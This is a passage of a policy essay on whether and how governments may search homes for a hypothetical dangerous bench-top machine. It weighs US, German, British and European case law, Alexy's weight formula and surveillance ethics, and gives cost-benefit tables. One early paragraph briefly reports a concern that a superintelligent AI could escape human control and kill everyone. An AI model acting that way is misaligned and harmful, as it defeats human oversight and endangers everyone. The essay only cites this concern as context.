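The two sides are closer in practice than the argument suggests, because Toner supports delaying the spread of a dangerous ability for a limited time, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", as long as governments use that time to prepare. The value of a delay depends on how much AI helps attackers. Suppose AI multiplies their chance of success by r, and new defences would stop half of all attacks. In the invented country, a perfect restriction on AI would avert 100 × (r − 1) deaths a year, and the defences would avert 50 × r. At the earlier figure of 1.4, the restriction would avert 40 deaths and the defences 70. Both would avert the same number if AI doubled the chance of success, and above that the restriction would avert more for as long as it lasted.

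But a restriction may not last. If AI made success four times as likely, a restriction that held for six months would avert 150 deaths. Defences that took three years to build would avert 200 deaths a year once in place, or 1,400 by the end of the first decade. A government could do both without searching homes.

This calculation leaves out the danger that most concerns Scher and colleagues, which is that a superintelligent AI escapes human control and kills everyone. Defences built up gradually after each attack would not protect against such an AI. Toner explicitly excludes this danger from her argument and is more open to chip controls aimed at the most advanced models. Companies may train those models on clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, which inspectors would find in data centres rather than homes.

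## Setting the grounds and safeguards for entry

If officials in the invented country still want to enter homes to find machines that are already there, legislators have to decide how much evidence officers need first, and whether to require less because the weapon could kill 1,000 people.

The two main standards in American law are probable cause and reasonable suspicion. To search a home, police ordinarily need probable cause, a fair probability that they will find evidence of a crime there. Reasonable suspicion, the standard for street stops, is weaker but must still rest on specific facts. Courts decline to express either standard as a percentage. The legal scholar C. M. A. McCauliff asked federal judges to do so, and in 1982 reported averages of about 46% for probable cause and 31% for reasonable suspicion.

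By that measure, most of the remote screening in the invented country falls far short. If the law bans the standard machine, 9% of homes flagged by one check contain something illegal, compared with 90% of homes flagged by two, so a judge could grant a warrant only for the second group. If the law bans only the 20 altered machines, searching a home flagged once has about a one in 5,300 chance of finding one, and searching a home flagged twice still has less than a 2% chance. About one in 115,000 homes flagged once belongs to somebody who will attempt an attack that year.

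### When graver danger lowers the bar

In *Brinegar v. United States* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the search of a car carrying illegal liquor through Oklahoma. Justice Robert Jackson dissented. He thought that exceptions to the usual rules should depend partly on the gravity of the offence. Suppose somebody kidnaps a child and officers search every car leaving the neighbourhood. The officers could not show probable cause for any particular car, but Jackson would "strive hard" to uphold the roadblock if it was the only way to save the child's life. He would not do the same "to salvage a few bottles of bourbon".

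His example is narrower than it looks. The crime has certainly happened, the child is in danger now, and the kidnapper is probably in one of a limited number of cars. Officers only need to find out which one. In the invented country, officials don't know whether anybody is planning an attack this month, or in which city. They also want to search bedrooms, which is much more intrusive than searching a car boot.

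Half a century later, the court refused to let the danger of a weapon make up for a lack of evidence. An anonymous caller had told Miami police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found three young men there, frisked them all and took a gun from the one in plaid, who was 15. In *Florida v. J.L.*, Justice Ginsburg (2000) wrote for a unanimous court that the frisk was unlawful because the call gave police no way to test whether the caller knew about a gun.

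Florida had asked for an exception for firearms. Ginsburg replied that anybody with a grudge could then subject an enemy to an embarrassing search with one phone call. She also doubted that the exception would stay limited to guns. Several lower courts already assumed that people with large amounts of drugs also carry guns, so police could soon demand the same exception for drugs. But she left open whether a report of a bomb would need to be as reliable as a report of a gun.

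A hoaxer can report a bomb as easily as a gun, so both of her objections apply to bombs too. The better argument for treating bombs differently is that police may have no time to check the report. This urgency more readily justifies quick, limited steps, such as clearing a building or bringing in a sniffer dog, than searching every flat inside.

In *Let's Not Bury TERRY*, Slobogin (1998) argues that a search is reasonable if its justification is "roughly proportionate to the level of intrusion". Officers would need strong evidence to search a house and less to glance into a garden. The seriousness of a past crime would make no difference, because a house search feels the same to the family whether police want a murder weapon or a forged cheque. *The Fourth Amendment's Hidden Intrusion Doctrine* argues that the Supreme Court already weighs intrusion this way, without admitting it, when it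 decides whether police had probable cause.

Slobogin would rarely let a future danger reduce the evidence the government needs. The government would have to identify a specific danger at a particular time and place, show that it could not gather the usual evidence soon enough, and use the least intrusive method that works. He also notes that officials who say a danger is both widespread and impossible to detect must have detected it somehow to prove that it is widespread. That method might also supply the evidence for a warrant.

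There is an obvious objection, which is that a sensible person would act on a slighter suspicion of a bomb than of a stolen bicycle. Simple arithmetic supports this:

lowest acceptable chance = harm done by the search ÷ harm the search would avert if the suspicion is right

Suppose that a search does a thousandth as much harm as a death. One in ten attempts with the bench-top machine succeeds and kills 1,000 people, so an attempt kills 100 on average. Under the formula, officers could then search any home with more than one chance in 100,000 of hosting an attempt. Homes flagged by a single check fall just short of that threshold. But if the weapon killed a million people instead of 1,000, the threshold would fall to one in 100 million. A home picked at random has one chance in ten million, so a danger this grave would allow officers to search every home in the country without any evidence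 about a particular one.

### The German requirement of a specific danger

German police came close to acting on such reasoning after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some of the attackers had lived in Germany, so police searched official records for "sleepers", terrorists who live inconspicuously until they strike. They looked for Muslim men aged 18 to 40 from listed countries who were current or former students. In North Rhine-Westphalia alone, universities and public registries handed over about 5.2 million records, of which 11,004 matched. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* (2006), the nationwide search had not led police to any sleepers.

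A Moroccan student at Duisburg University challenged the screening. The state's police law allowed it only in a "present danger", but the lower courts had held that the mere possibility of an attack was enough because the damage would be so great. The constitutional court overruled them by six votes to two. It agreed that police can be allowed to show a lower probability when the harm is graver, but even for the gravest harms they must show a sufficient probability, based on facts, that damage will occur in the foreseeable future. A general threat of terrorism does not meet that standard. The probability required also depends on how intrusive the measure is and how likely it is to succeed.

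Justice Evelyn Haas dissented, defending what she called "reverse proportionality", the principle that the greater the possible damage, the less likely it needs to be to justify a search. She thought the intrusion was minor because public bodies already held the data and a computer quickly discarded most of it. She wrote that one person's burden does not grow because the police check millions of others. That argument is fair for a record check that takes seconds, but it does not support searching 109,400 homes, where every household bears the full intrusion.

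Haas also warned that screening would be useless if police had to wait until an attack was imminent. The majority had largely met this concern, since it did not require an imminent attack and accepted that a danger supported by specific facts can last a long time, as one from sleepers might.

In the invented country, one attempt a year is a general threat, so a German court would probably reject screening based on that rate alone. But if police intercepted a message in which an unnamed owner in one city discussed using the machine next month, they would have a specific danger without a suspect, much like Jackson's kidnapping example. They could then ask to screen that city's sales records. This position is the most convincing of those considered here because it lets the gravity of the threat reduce the evidence officials need but still requires them to know something about an actual plot.

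In February 2008, the German court applied similar reasoning to secret online searches, in which officials break into a computer remotely and read its contents. It required facts that indicate a concrete danger to an exceptionally important interest, such as human life. Officials don't have to show that harm is imminent if the facts point to particular people as the source of the danger. A judge must normally approve the search in advance.

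In 2025 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered software that police secretly install on a phone to read encrypted messages as the owner sends them. The court's *Trojaner II* (2025) calls this a very serious interference with the secrecy of telecommunications and with the owner's right to a secure device. Police may use such software only for offences that carry sentences of more than three years, according to AFP's *Germany's top court limits use of police spy software* (2025). The judges also faulted the law on full online searches because the legislature had not named one of the rights the law restricts. That law stays in force until the legislature fixes it, according to heise online's *Constitutional Court*.

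Here police must show that the offence is serious, in addition to having evidence. Whether a possession offence qualifies then depends largely on its maximum sentence. The British offence of possessing an AI generator of abuse images carries up to five years in prison. heise online's *State Trojan ruling* notes that the German judges left open whether some offences with a five-year maximum are serious enough. A legislature could also get round this requirement by raising the maximum sentence.

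### Searching one home on individual suspicion

*Camenzind v. Switzerland* (1997) shows that a search can be lawful even when the danger is slight. Swiss officials monitoring radio traffic overheard a private conversation on an unauthorised cordless telephone and traced it to Camenzind. Before searching his home, an official let him read the file and telephone a lawyer. The search lasted almost two hours and covered the whole house, but the official only checked the telephones and television sets. He did not look inside furniture, read documents or seize anything.

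No judge had approved the search of Camenzind's home. The European Court of Human Rights said that searches without a judge's approval required very strict limits, and found that Swiss law set such limits by restricting who could order a search, who could carry it out and at what hours. It held that Switzerland had not violated Camenzind's right to respect for his home. However, it found that he had been denied an effective remedy, because the Swiss courts would not examine his complaint once the search was over.

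The case is a good model for how to search for the bench-top machine. The evidence pointed to one home, and the official looked only at things that might be the telephone. An officer looking for a machine the size of an oven has no reason to open a desk drawer. But a vial or a memory stick could be anywhere in the house, so a search for one can hardly be as restrained.

### Inspecting without suspicion

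Cities inspect homes for faulty wiring and blocked drains without any reason to suspect a particular household. Prosecutors in San Francisco charged a tenant, Roland Camara, after he repeatedly refused to let a housing inspector in without a warrant. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the US Supreme Court ruled that the inspector needed one, but it made such warrants easy to get. Inspectors can justify a warrant by the age of the buildings, the condition of the area or the time since the last inspection, and need no evidence about the particular home.

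Supporters of a search for the machines could use much of this reasoning. The court said that nobody can see bad wiring from the street and doubted that any other method would find enough of it. The same is true of a machine in a basement. But the court also relied on the fact that housing inspectors are not looking for evidence of crime, whereas officers searching for a banned machine would be. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), it struck down police roadblocks set up to find drugs, because their main purpose was ordinary crime control. It added that a suitable roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack would almost certainly be lawful.

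Slobogin finds the distinction between inspections and criminal searches odd, since it gives suspected criminals more protection than people nobody suspects. He has a point about privacy, because people don't want a stranger in their bedroom whatever the purpose of the visit. But the consequences differ, since a family with bad wiring gets an order to repair it, while the owner of a banned machine may go to prison.

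Businesses have less protection. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police entered a Brooklyn scrapyard without a warrant, asked for its licence and its record of vehicles, and found stolen cars. The Supreme Court upheld the search because scrapyards are a closely regulated industry. But even in such an industry, inspections without a warrant are allowed only if the regulations serve a substantial public interest, surprise visits are necessary to enforce them, and the law limits when, where and what inspectors may search.

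In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the court struck down a rule that made hotel owners show police their guest registers on demand or risk jail. The rule was invalid because it gave owners no chance to have a neutral person review the demand first. The court said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and scrapyards. The sale of DNA synthesisers might one day be added. But a hobbyist's spare room is part of a home, and it should keep a home's legal protection even if the hobby is classed as closely regulated.

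### Inspections that come with a licence

A licence can make home visits a condition of owning something dangerous. In Britain, police usually visit people who apply to keep a gun, check that they can store it securely and ask about their circumstances. Certificates normally last five years, and Home Office guidance allows police to visit holders unannounced during that time if they have specific intelligence of a risk. The guidance gives them no power to force entry, so if the holder refuses to let them in, they need a warrant or another lawful ground to enter. They can also consider revoking the certificate if they think the holder is a danger to the public.

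This is far less intrusive than a sweep, because owners know about the visits before they apply and officers know what they have come to see. If the invented country licensed all 10,000 machines and visited each owner once every five years, it would make 2,000 visits a year. At three hours each, including travel, the visits would take 6,000 hours, compared with 2.2 million for searching the flagged homes.

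Attackers would be the least likely to apply for a licence, but if the maker's records show that it delivered a machine to an address with no licence, police have a specific reason to ask questions there and perhaps to seek a warrant. There would be no such record for a machine built at home.

Police also learn more from a home visit about how a gun is stored than about the person who owns it. In August 2021 Jake Davison killed five people in Plymouth with a shotgun he held lawfully. Police had taken it away after he assaulted two teenagers, and had returned it a few weeks before the killings. They already knew about the assault, which was the most important fact about him, and another inspection of his home would have added little.

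A licence that requires owners to accept inspections is harder to justify for general-purpose equipment. Someone who dislikes police visits can reasonably do without a gun, but hardly anyone can do without a computer. Treating every owner of a capable computer as having agreed to inspections would in effect create a general search power.

### Sensing from outside the home

These rules can apply even when officials stay outside. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing cannabis in his Oregon house. They pointed a thermal imager at it from a parked car and saw that part of it was unusually warm, as strong lamps would make it. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this was a search. It said police need a warrant to learn details about the inside of a home with technology that is not in general public use, if they could otherwise learn those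 details only by entering.

If the invented country's sensors work like the imager, American law would treat screening 10 million homes as 10 million searches. Officials could not justify the screening by its own results, so most of the two-check plan would fail before anyone visited a home.

The legal status of utility records is less clear. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), residents in Illinois objected to electricity meters that recorded their consumption every 15 minutes. A federal appeals court agreed that collecting such detailed data was a search, because it can show when people are at home and what they are doing. But it found the search reasonable, since the city collected the data to run its electricity network, not to prosecute anyone. The judges warned that they might decide otherwise if the city took readings more often or made them easily available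 to police. Sacramento's regular lists for the police came much closer to what the judges warned about.

The U.S. Supreme Court has increasingly protected location data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police conduct a search when they obtain a long record of a phone's movements from the phone company. It extended that holding to short periods in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), decided six to three on 29 June. After a robbery at a credit union in Virginia, police had obtained a "geofence" warrant, which ordered Google to supply data on every phone within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the robbery. Google first gave them data without names. Officers then selected some of the phones and obtained two hours of location data for them, including places outside the 150-metre radius. Finally, they obtained three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

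The court rejected the government's arguments that two hours of data was too little to count as a search and that Chatrie had shared it with Google voluntarily. It noted that Google could place a phone within about 20 metres and even identify which floor of a building it was on. The court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the appeals court. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have gone further, because the warrant let officers choose whose data to examine more closely without returning to a judge. The court left police free to act without a warrant in a real emergency.

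In *Chatrie*, the court distinguished location data from the bank records and dialled numbers that police can still obtain without a warrant. A manufacturer's list of customers for the bench-top machine probably belongs with those records. Police who know of a specific plot could therefore start with that list, which identifies buyers without revealing what anybody does at home.

### Two British powers of 2026

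Britain has made it easier for police to enter a home when the evidence is strong but the danger is modest. Since 29 June 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has allowed them to enter premises without a warrant to look for stolen goods that somebody has tracked electronically, from mobile phones to farm machinery. The government's original proposal required authorisation from an officer of at least the rank of inspector, who is senior to the constable at the door but not independent of the police.

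The justification for entering without a warrant is that a thief may move a phone before police can reach a magistrate. In its *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, DWF advises forces to record the tracking data, the alternatives they considered and why entry was urgent. Its accompanying guide to the Act adds that officers should note why they could not practicably get a warrant. Those records matter because nobody outside the police sees the evidence until after the entry.

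A tracker is better evidence than almost anything the invented country's officials have, because it links a particular object to a particular place. Its usefulness depends on the building. A signal accurate to 20 metres may identify a farmhouse beyond doubt, but in a block of flats it could cover dozens of families. Legislators who want to copy this power should require evidence that identifies the particular dwelling. They should also resist extending the power from stolen goods to illegal ones, because the owner of a stolen phone asks the police to find it, while nobody has agreed to a tracker in a hobbyist's machine.

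The same Act lets police seize, keep and destroy bladed articles they find on private property. In July 2026, DWF still listed the wider knife measures as still to come. As ministers explained the proposal, officers must have reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody is likely to use the blade in unlawful violence. They must also already be on the premises lawfully, so the power does not itself let them enter.

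The law on knives deals sensibly with dual-use items. Nearly every kitchen contains knives, and owning them is legal. Whether officers can take a particular blade depends on its likely use, which they may be able to judge from threats or a history of violence. A similar rule for dual-use bench-top machines would let officers who were in a house for another reason remove one from somebody who had threatened to harm people with it. Officers might then look for pretexts to enter homes, so the law should require them to record why they entered and should give the owner a quick hearing to seek the item's return.

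### Inspections that reveal less

International weapons inspectors face a similar problem on a larger scale, since a chemical plant may contain both evidence of a weapon and legitimate commercial secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with this through "managed access". When one member suspects another of cheating and demands an inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products. It can also ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means.

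An officer checking a bench-top machine could work in much the same way, letting the owner put away letters and switch off screens, then testing only whether anyone has altered the machine. This method works for bulky equipment but poorly for vials and files, because an owner who may cover things up can cover those too. The treaty allows up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their access to the site, which is long enough to move a small object. No member demanded such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so the rules for them have had little practical testing.

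Garfinkel's sniffer dog goes further, because it reveals only whether something is illegal. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that police do not conduct a search when a dog sniffs a lawfully stopped car for drugs, because nobody has a legitimate interest in hiding contraband. Justice David Souter dissented, arguing that dogs are infallible only in legal theory. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), the court held that police do conduct a search when they bring a drug-sniffing dog onto the porch of a house.

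Such a test depends on the definition of the banned item. If the standard machine were legal to own, a detector for it would expose 9,992 harmless hobbyists in the invented city. A detector for altered machines would avoid that, but would have to be very accurate. If 20 homes in 10 million had an altered machine, the detector could give a false alarm in only about one home in 500,000 for half its alarms to be right.

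### A checklist of safeguards

Legislators who still want a power of entry can use this table to check a draft.

| Safeguard | What the law should require | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Independent authorisation | A judge or other outsider approves each entry on stated facts | Officers treat a hunch or a general fear as evidence |
| Narrow scope | The order names the home, the item and the hours, and officers look only where the item would fit | A search for one machine becomes a search through a family's life |
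| Limits on reuse | Officials delete mistaken matches and keep other data for equally grave dangers | A weapons database becomes a tool against petty crime |
| Compensation | The state pays for damage and lost use without proof of fault | Innocent households pay for everybody's protection |
| Published hit rates | Officials report searches, finds, injuries and false alarms, by area and group | A useless or biased programme survives on its rare successes |
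| Expiry date | The power ends after a few years unless legislators renew it | An emergency measure outlives the emergency |

How well a judge's approval protects people depends on the legal standard and the information the judge receives. A court in Düsseldorf authorised the German data screening, and two higher courts upheld it, before the constitutional court found that all three had applied too low a standard. In the Georgia raid that injured a baby, the officer who obtained the warrant had not watched the house. Officers should therefore have to tell the judge how often the screening is wrong and what less intrusive steps they have tried. In an emergency, they could enter without prior approval, as long as a judge reviewed the decision within a day or two.

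Germany offers a workable rule for the reuse of data. The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) held that federal police may reuse data from surveillance inside a home only in an urgent danger, and data from secret computer searches only if there is a looming danger in the individual case. A rule like this would stop officials who search for a weapon from using what they learn to find cannabis growers.

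Compensation matters most to people who have done nothing wrong. In his *Brinegar* dissent, Jackson pointed out that courts enforce the search rules mainly by excluding evidence from trials, which does nothing for a household where officers found no evidence. Compensation would help those people directly and give officials a reason to be careful. If the invented country paid $500 for each mistaken search, it would spend about $50 million a year with one check and about $500,000 with two.

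Officials often keep using a method without publishing whether it works. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, but the U.S. Supreme Court noted in 2026 that their success rate was still uncertain. In Germany, heise online reports that police use their phone software mainly for drug cases, but that the public does not know which other offences they use it to investigate.

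An expiry date forces legislators to look at the figures on how a search power is used, but the date has to apply to the power itself. When Maryland's law requiring police to report SWAT raids expired, police no longer had to report the raids but could still carry them out.

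## Weighing the danger against the intrusion

Suppose the maker of the bench-top machine checks its customers, and the checks stop 60% of attempts, a more cautious figure than the 80% used earlier. Expected deaths in the invented country fall from 100 a year to 40. Officials then propose to search the 109,400 flagged homes as well. If the screening finds only 20% of would-be attackers, the searches avert eight deaths a year, or one for every 13,675 searches.

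If the searches were as dangerous as Maryland's SWAT deployments, about 1 in 900 would kill a civilian. Armed raids are therefore unjustified even if the loss of privacy is ignored. Daytime visits by officers who knock are harder to judge because they rarely hurt anyone.

Putting the danger and the intrusion in dollars allows a rough comparison. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at about $13 million when it assesses safety rules. At that value, the visits are worthwhile only if each one costs less than about $950, counting officers' time, damage and the family's distress. If an officer costs $50 an hour (an invented figure), 20 officer-hours come to $1,000, so the searches would cost more than they are worth even if no family minded them.

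Families do mind searches, so the table assumes a greater harm from each one. It treats a search as a thousandth as bad as a death, the figure used earlier to work out how much suspicion officers need. A programme passes if it prevents at least one death for every 1,000 searches.

| Assumption | Searches | Deaths averted | Searches per death averted | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller checks, and screening that finds 20% of attackers | 109,400 | 8 | 13,675 | No |
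| A second check, which also finds 20% of attackers | 10,024 | 1.6 | 6,265 | No |
| No seller checks | 109,400 | 20 | 5,470 | No |
| Screening finds 95% of attackers | 109,400 | 38 | 2,879 | No |
| One sweep prevents attacks for ten years | 109,400 | 80 | 1,368 | No |
| Screening never flags a home without a machine | 9,500 | 8 | 1,188 | No |
| Attempts are 20 times as common, or 20 times as deadly | 109,400 | 160 | 684 | Yes |
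| Two checks, each finding 95% of attackers | 10,024 | 36 | 278 | Yes |

Even a sensor that never flagged a home without a machine would not justify the programme, because nearly all the owners are harmless too. Nor would ten years of benefit from a single sweep be enough. Supporters could fairly argue that one sweep might prevent attacks for years, since seized machines stay seized, but ten years is a generous assumption when the maker sells 1,000 new machines a year.

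Evidence that attacks are far more common or far deadlier would reverse the verdict. But if there had been twenty times as many attempts, about two attacks a year would have succeeded before the seller checks began, and nobody could have overlooked that. Two independent checks would also reverse the verdict if each found at least half of the attackers, but officials would struggle to show that they did because there are so few attempts to test them on.

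Licence visits need to prevent much less harm to be worthwhile. If each of the 2,000 yearly visits is a tenth as bad as a search, together they do as much harm as one death every five years, so they would be justified if they prevented slightly more than that.

### Alexy's weight formula

Judges rarely have figures like these, and they often have to compare things that nobody counts, such as privacy and public safety. In *On Balancing and Subsumption*, the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy (2003) offers a formula for such comparisons. It starts from the rule that the more a measure damages one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one.

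Alexy grades each side as light, moderate or serious, and gives these grades the values 1, 2 and 4. In one of his examples, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered health warnings on tobacco a light interference with the producers' freedom to do business. The health risks of smoking were serious, so the court called it obvious that the warnings were justified. A total ban on tobacco would have been a serious interference.

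The full formula also includes the general importance of each principle, apart from the particular case (its "abstract weight"), and the reliability of the evidence. Reliable evidence counts as 1, plausible evidence as 1/2, and evidence that is merely "not evidently false" as 1/4:

score = (seriousness of the danger × abstract weight × reliability) ÷ (seriousness of the intrusion × abstract weight × reliability)

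A score above 1 favours the measure. Alexy instead puts the restricted right on top of the fraction, but the verdicts are the same.

A weapon that kills 1,000 people is a serious danger, so it scores 4. The intrusions are certain to happen, so their reliability is 1. If the abstract weights are equal, they cancel out, leaving only the evidence about the danger to assess.

| Measure | Seriousness of intrusion | Score if evidence is not evidently false | Score if evidence is plausible | Score if evidence is reliable |
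|---|---|---|---|---|
| General home searches | 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Licence inspections | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Seller checks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The evidence about the machine is plausible at best, since nobody knows how many owners would attempt an attack. That halves the danger score from 4 to 2. General home searches score 0.5, because the intrusion counts for twice as much as the danger. Seller checks score 2, because they burden harmless customers so little that a plausible danger is enough to justify them.

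Licence inspections score exactly 1, which is a tie. Alexy says that balancing does not determine a result in a tie, and the legislature may choose. A court that followed him would uphold licence inspections if the legislature wanted them, but would not require the legislature to adopt them. He finds the same tie in the German court's decision to uphold the ban on cannabis. The court accepted that the evidence for the ban was uncertain but "maintainable", which Alexy scores as 1/2. Even a serious danger then counts for only 2, so the ban could be constitutional only if its interference with liberty was no worse than moderate.

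A tie is less helpful to legislators, who still have to decide. They can consider what the formula leaves out, such as how many people the measure affects and how many lives it is likely to save. On the earlier figures, licence visits do well on both counts.

The assumption of equal abstract weights favours privacy. Alexy gives the right to life a higher abstract weight than general freedom of action. If life scored 4 and the privacy of the home 2, every score in the table would double, and general home searches on plausible evidence would tie. But reliability also covers what the measure would achieve. If officials cannot show that their screening finds attackers, reliability is only 1/4, and the searches score 0.5 even with the doubling.

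Scoring a real dispute can show where the two sides disagree. In *Structuring balancing within rational standards*, Gorzoni tests the formula on the German court decision about data screening in the search for "sleepers", described earlier. A general fear of terrorism might count as a serious danger supported by the weakest kind of evidence, or 4 × 1/4. If the intrusion was moderate, the screening scores 0.5 and fails, as the majority held. If it was minor, as Justice Haas thought, the screening scores 1, and the court should have left the choice to the legislature.

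### Objections to balancing

The legal scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis attacked this way of reasoning in *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009). He argued that talk of weighing makes a moral choice look like a neutral measurement, although privacy and safety have no common unit. Thomas Riehm makes a narrower complaint, that Alexy is not transparent about how he forms the scale in his formula.

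The choice of numbers can change the result even when the facts stay the same. If the grades were worth 1, 2 and 3 instead of 1, 2 and 4, a serious danger on plausible evidence would count for 1.5, and licence inspections would lose instead of tying.

Alexy doubles the value at each step because he thinks a right becomes increasingly hard to override as the intrusion gets worse. He describes a finer scale of nine steps, with values from 1 to 256. On that scale, life imprisonment for throwing a cigar stub into the street would be a very serious interference for a trivial reason, so freedom outweighs the reason by 256 to 1. He thinks the grades stop making sense beyond nine steps, and asks what "seriously slightly moderate" could mean. He accepts that the numbers only illustrate the structure of an argument whose real premises are judgements. An assessor can therefore rely on a result that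 holds when the scale changes, as the results for home searches and seller checks do here. A score close to 1 should be treated as undecided.

Alexy uses a case about the satirical magazine Titanic to show that such judgements can be reasoned. The magazine had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple", and a lower court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks in damages. The constitutional court considered damages a serious interference with free speech. It found that "born Murderer", one of a series of jokes about people's names, did the officer moderate harm at most, which did not justify damages, but that "cripple" was humiliating enough to justify them. People can dispute either assessment, but the court gave reasons that they can examine.

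Tsakyrakis's deeper objection is that balancing turns rights into mere interests, which enough other interests can always outweigh. In 1994 the European Court of Human Rights upheld Austria's seizure of a film that offended Catholics. Tsakyrakis thought the offence should not have counted against free expression at all, however many people felt it. Similarly, if thousands of neighbours dislike a man's home laboratory, their dislike adds nothing to the case for searching it.

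Alexy can partly answer this, because he thinks hardly any reason is strong enough to justify the gravest violations, such as publicly humiliating a disabled person. But a government could still claim to face a catastrophe that justifies one. It is safer to rule out some reasons and methods before weighing begins, including choosing which homes to search by their owners' ethnicity. Courts can do this and still use the four-step test. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* argues that his theory is only a partly accurate description of the German court's practice, so objections to the theory do not necessarily apply to the test that courts use.

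### Intruding on people who have done nothing

The table of search programmes gives the search of an innocent family the same weight as the search of an attacker. The philosophers Kira Vrist Rønn and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argue that intruding on the innocent needs a stronger justification. They borrow from Jeff McMahan's work on the ethics of war, in which a person is "liable" to defensive harm if they are implicated in an unjust threat and harming them would help to stop it. On their account, the state does not wrong a liable person by intruding on them, within limits, but it must show that it is avoiding a greater evil when it intrudes on anyone else.

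They also think it matters whether the state intends the intrusion. In one of their examples, an agency watching a known plotter cannot avoid collecting the personal details of 10,000 other people, which it has no interest in. In another, it deliberately collects the details of 10,000 people who are not suspects, to learn what leads to radicalisation. The loss of privacy is the same, but they think deliberate collection requires much greater benefits because it uses innocent people's private lives as a means.

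Searching the flagged homes is deliberate in this sense. Officers enter each of the 99,900 homes that have no machine to see what is there, not by accident while pursuing somebody else. Most of the people who do own a machine are not implicated in any threat either, even if a new law makes them offenders.

Rønn and Lippert-Rasmussen propose treating the harm of a deliberate intrusion as some multiple of the harm of an unintended one. Even the best programme in the table, which averts 36 deaths and does as much harm as ten deaths, would fail if that multiplier were four, because its harm would then equal 40 deaths.

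Rønn and Lippert-Rasmussen don't give the multiplier, but they argue that it is large. Many people accept that a just war may kill some civilians as a side effect, while almost nobody accepts bombing civilians on purpose, even to save more lives. Rønn and Lippert-Rasmussen see no reason why privacy should be different. It may be different because deliberate killing treats a person's life as expendable, while a careful search takes something that the family largely gets back. A multiplier above one is plausible, but the comparison with bombing does not show that it is as high as four. Rønn and Lippert-Rasmussen also allow that mass surveillance might be proportionate in an extreme emergency.

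*The teleological account of proportional surveillance* (Thomsen, 2019) defends a simpler view based on outcomes. Surveillance is proportionate if the good it does at least equals the bad, compared with what would have happened without it. If crime was about to fall anyway, the fall does not count as a benefit of newly installed cameras. Other moral rules may still forbid surveillance that passes this test.

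On this view, surveillance is justified even if its benefits only equal its harms. Kevin Macnish, another philosopher of surveillance, requires the benefits to clearly exceed the harms, because the harms of surveillance are real and nobody can measure harms and benefits precisely. Thomsen replies that this rule would forbid the use of a harmless health monitor of uncertain benefit, even if the person agreed to wear it, which seems absurd. That reply works for a harmless device, but home searches certainly do harm and their benefits are in doubt, so Macnish's caution suits them better.

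Thomsen also judges surveillance by what actually happens. If a strange but innocent person attracts suspicion, watching them is disproportionate, although the officer who reasonably decided to watch them deserves no blame. Officials deciding in advance can only use probabilities. But the idea explains why a family can justifiably complain about a search that was reasonable when officers began it, and so why compensation should not require proof of fault.

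A comparison with no surveillance at all would also credit searches with preventing deaths that seller checks could have prevented. In the published version of the article, Thomsen favours a wider condition that includes alternative courses of action. In the invented country, that condition reduces the number of prevented deaths credited to the searches from 20 to eight.

Thomsen (2020), in *An Unexceptional Theory of Morally Proportional Surveillance in Exceptional Circumstances*, written during the coronavirus pandemic, argues that an emergency only raises the stakes and does not change the rules, although governments often say it does. Suppose that surveillance normally has to do twice as much good as harm, but only one and a half times as much once a threat reaches 100. A programme that averts a threat of 99 and does 50 in harm would then be forbidden, while one that averts a threat of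 100 and does 66 in harm would be allowed. The victims of the slightly smaller threat could reasonably ask why a better programme was not used to protect them. Officials who declare an emergency over the bench-top machine should therefore have to say which number in their estimate has changed.

### Tiny chances of vast harm

Supporters of searches can raise the estimated benefit by including a worse attack. If the searches had one chance in a billion each year of preventing the death of all eight billion people alive, they would prevent eight more expected deaths a year, as many as the rest of the programme prevents. Counting future generations would raise the figure much further. The policy would then depend on whether the chance is one in a billion or one in a trillion, and nobody can tell which it is.

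Economists have had a similar argument about climate change. Martin Weitzman argued that past data are so uninformative about the most extreme outcomes that the risk of catastrophe can overwhelm an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. According to Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*, William Nordhaus replied that Weitzman's theorem implies the world would pay $10 trillion to remove a one-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike. The world was actually spending perhaps $4 million a year finding and tracking dangerous asteroids. People therefore don't behave as the theorem implies, but they may be neglecting the danger.

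The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, supports precautions against worst cases, partly because people neglect them. People sometimes fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss matters, even when it is unlikely. Politicians also delay when precautions impose burdens now and bring benefits much later. But in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein (2007) warns against panic as well as neglect, and insists on counting what people lose through precautions as well as through inaction.

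The American judge Richard Posner suggested in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) that when nobody knows the probability of a disaster, an official can start with the cost of the precaution and work out how likely the disaster would have to be to justify it. The 109,400 searches do as much harm as 109 deaths and prevent only eight, so they need to prevent another 101 to break even. If supporters fear an attack that would kill a million people, and the searches stop 20% of attackers, the searches are justified only if the yearly chance of such an attack is at least one in 2,000. Supporters would then have to defend that number with evidence about the machine.

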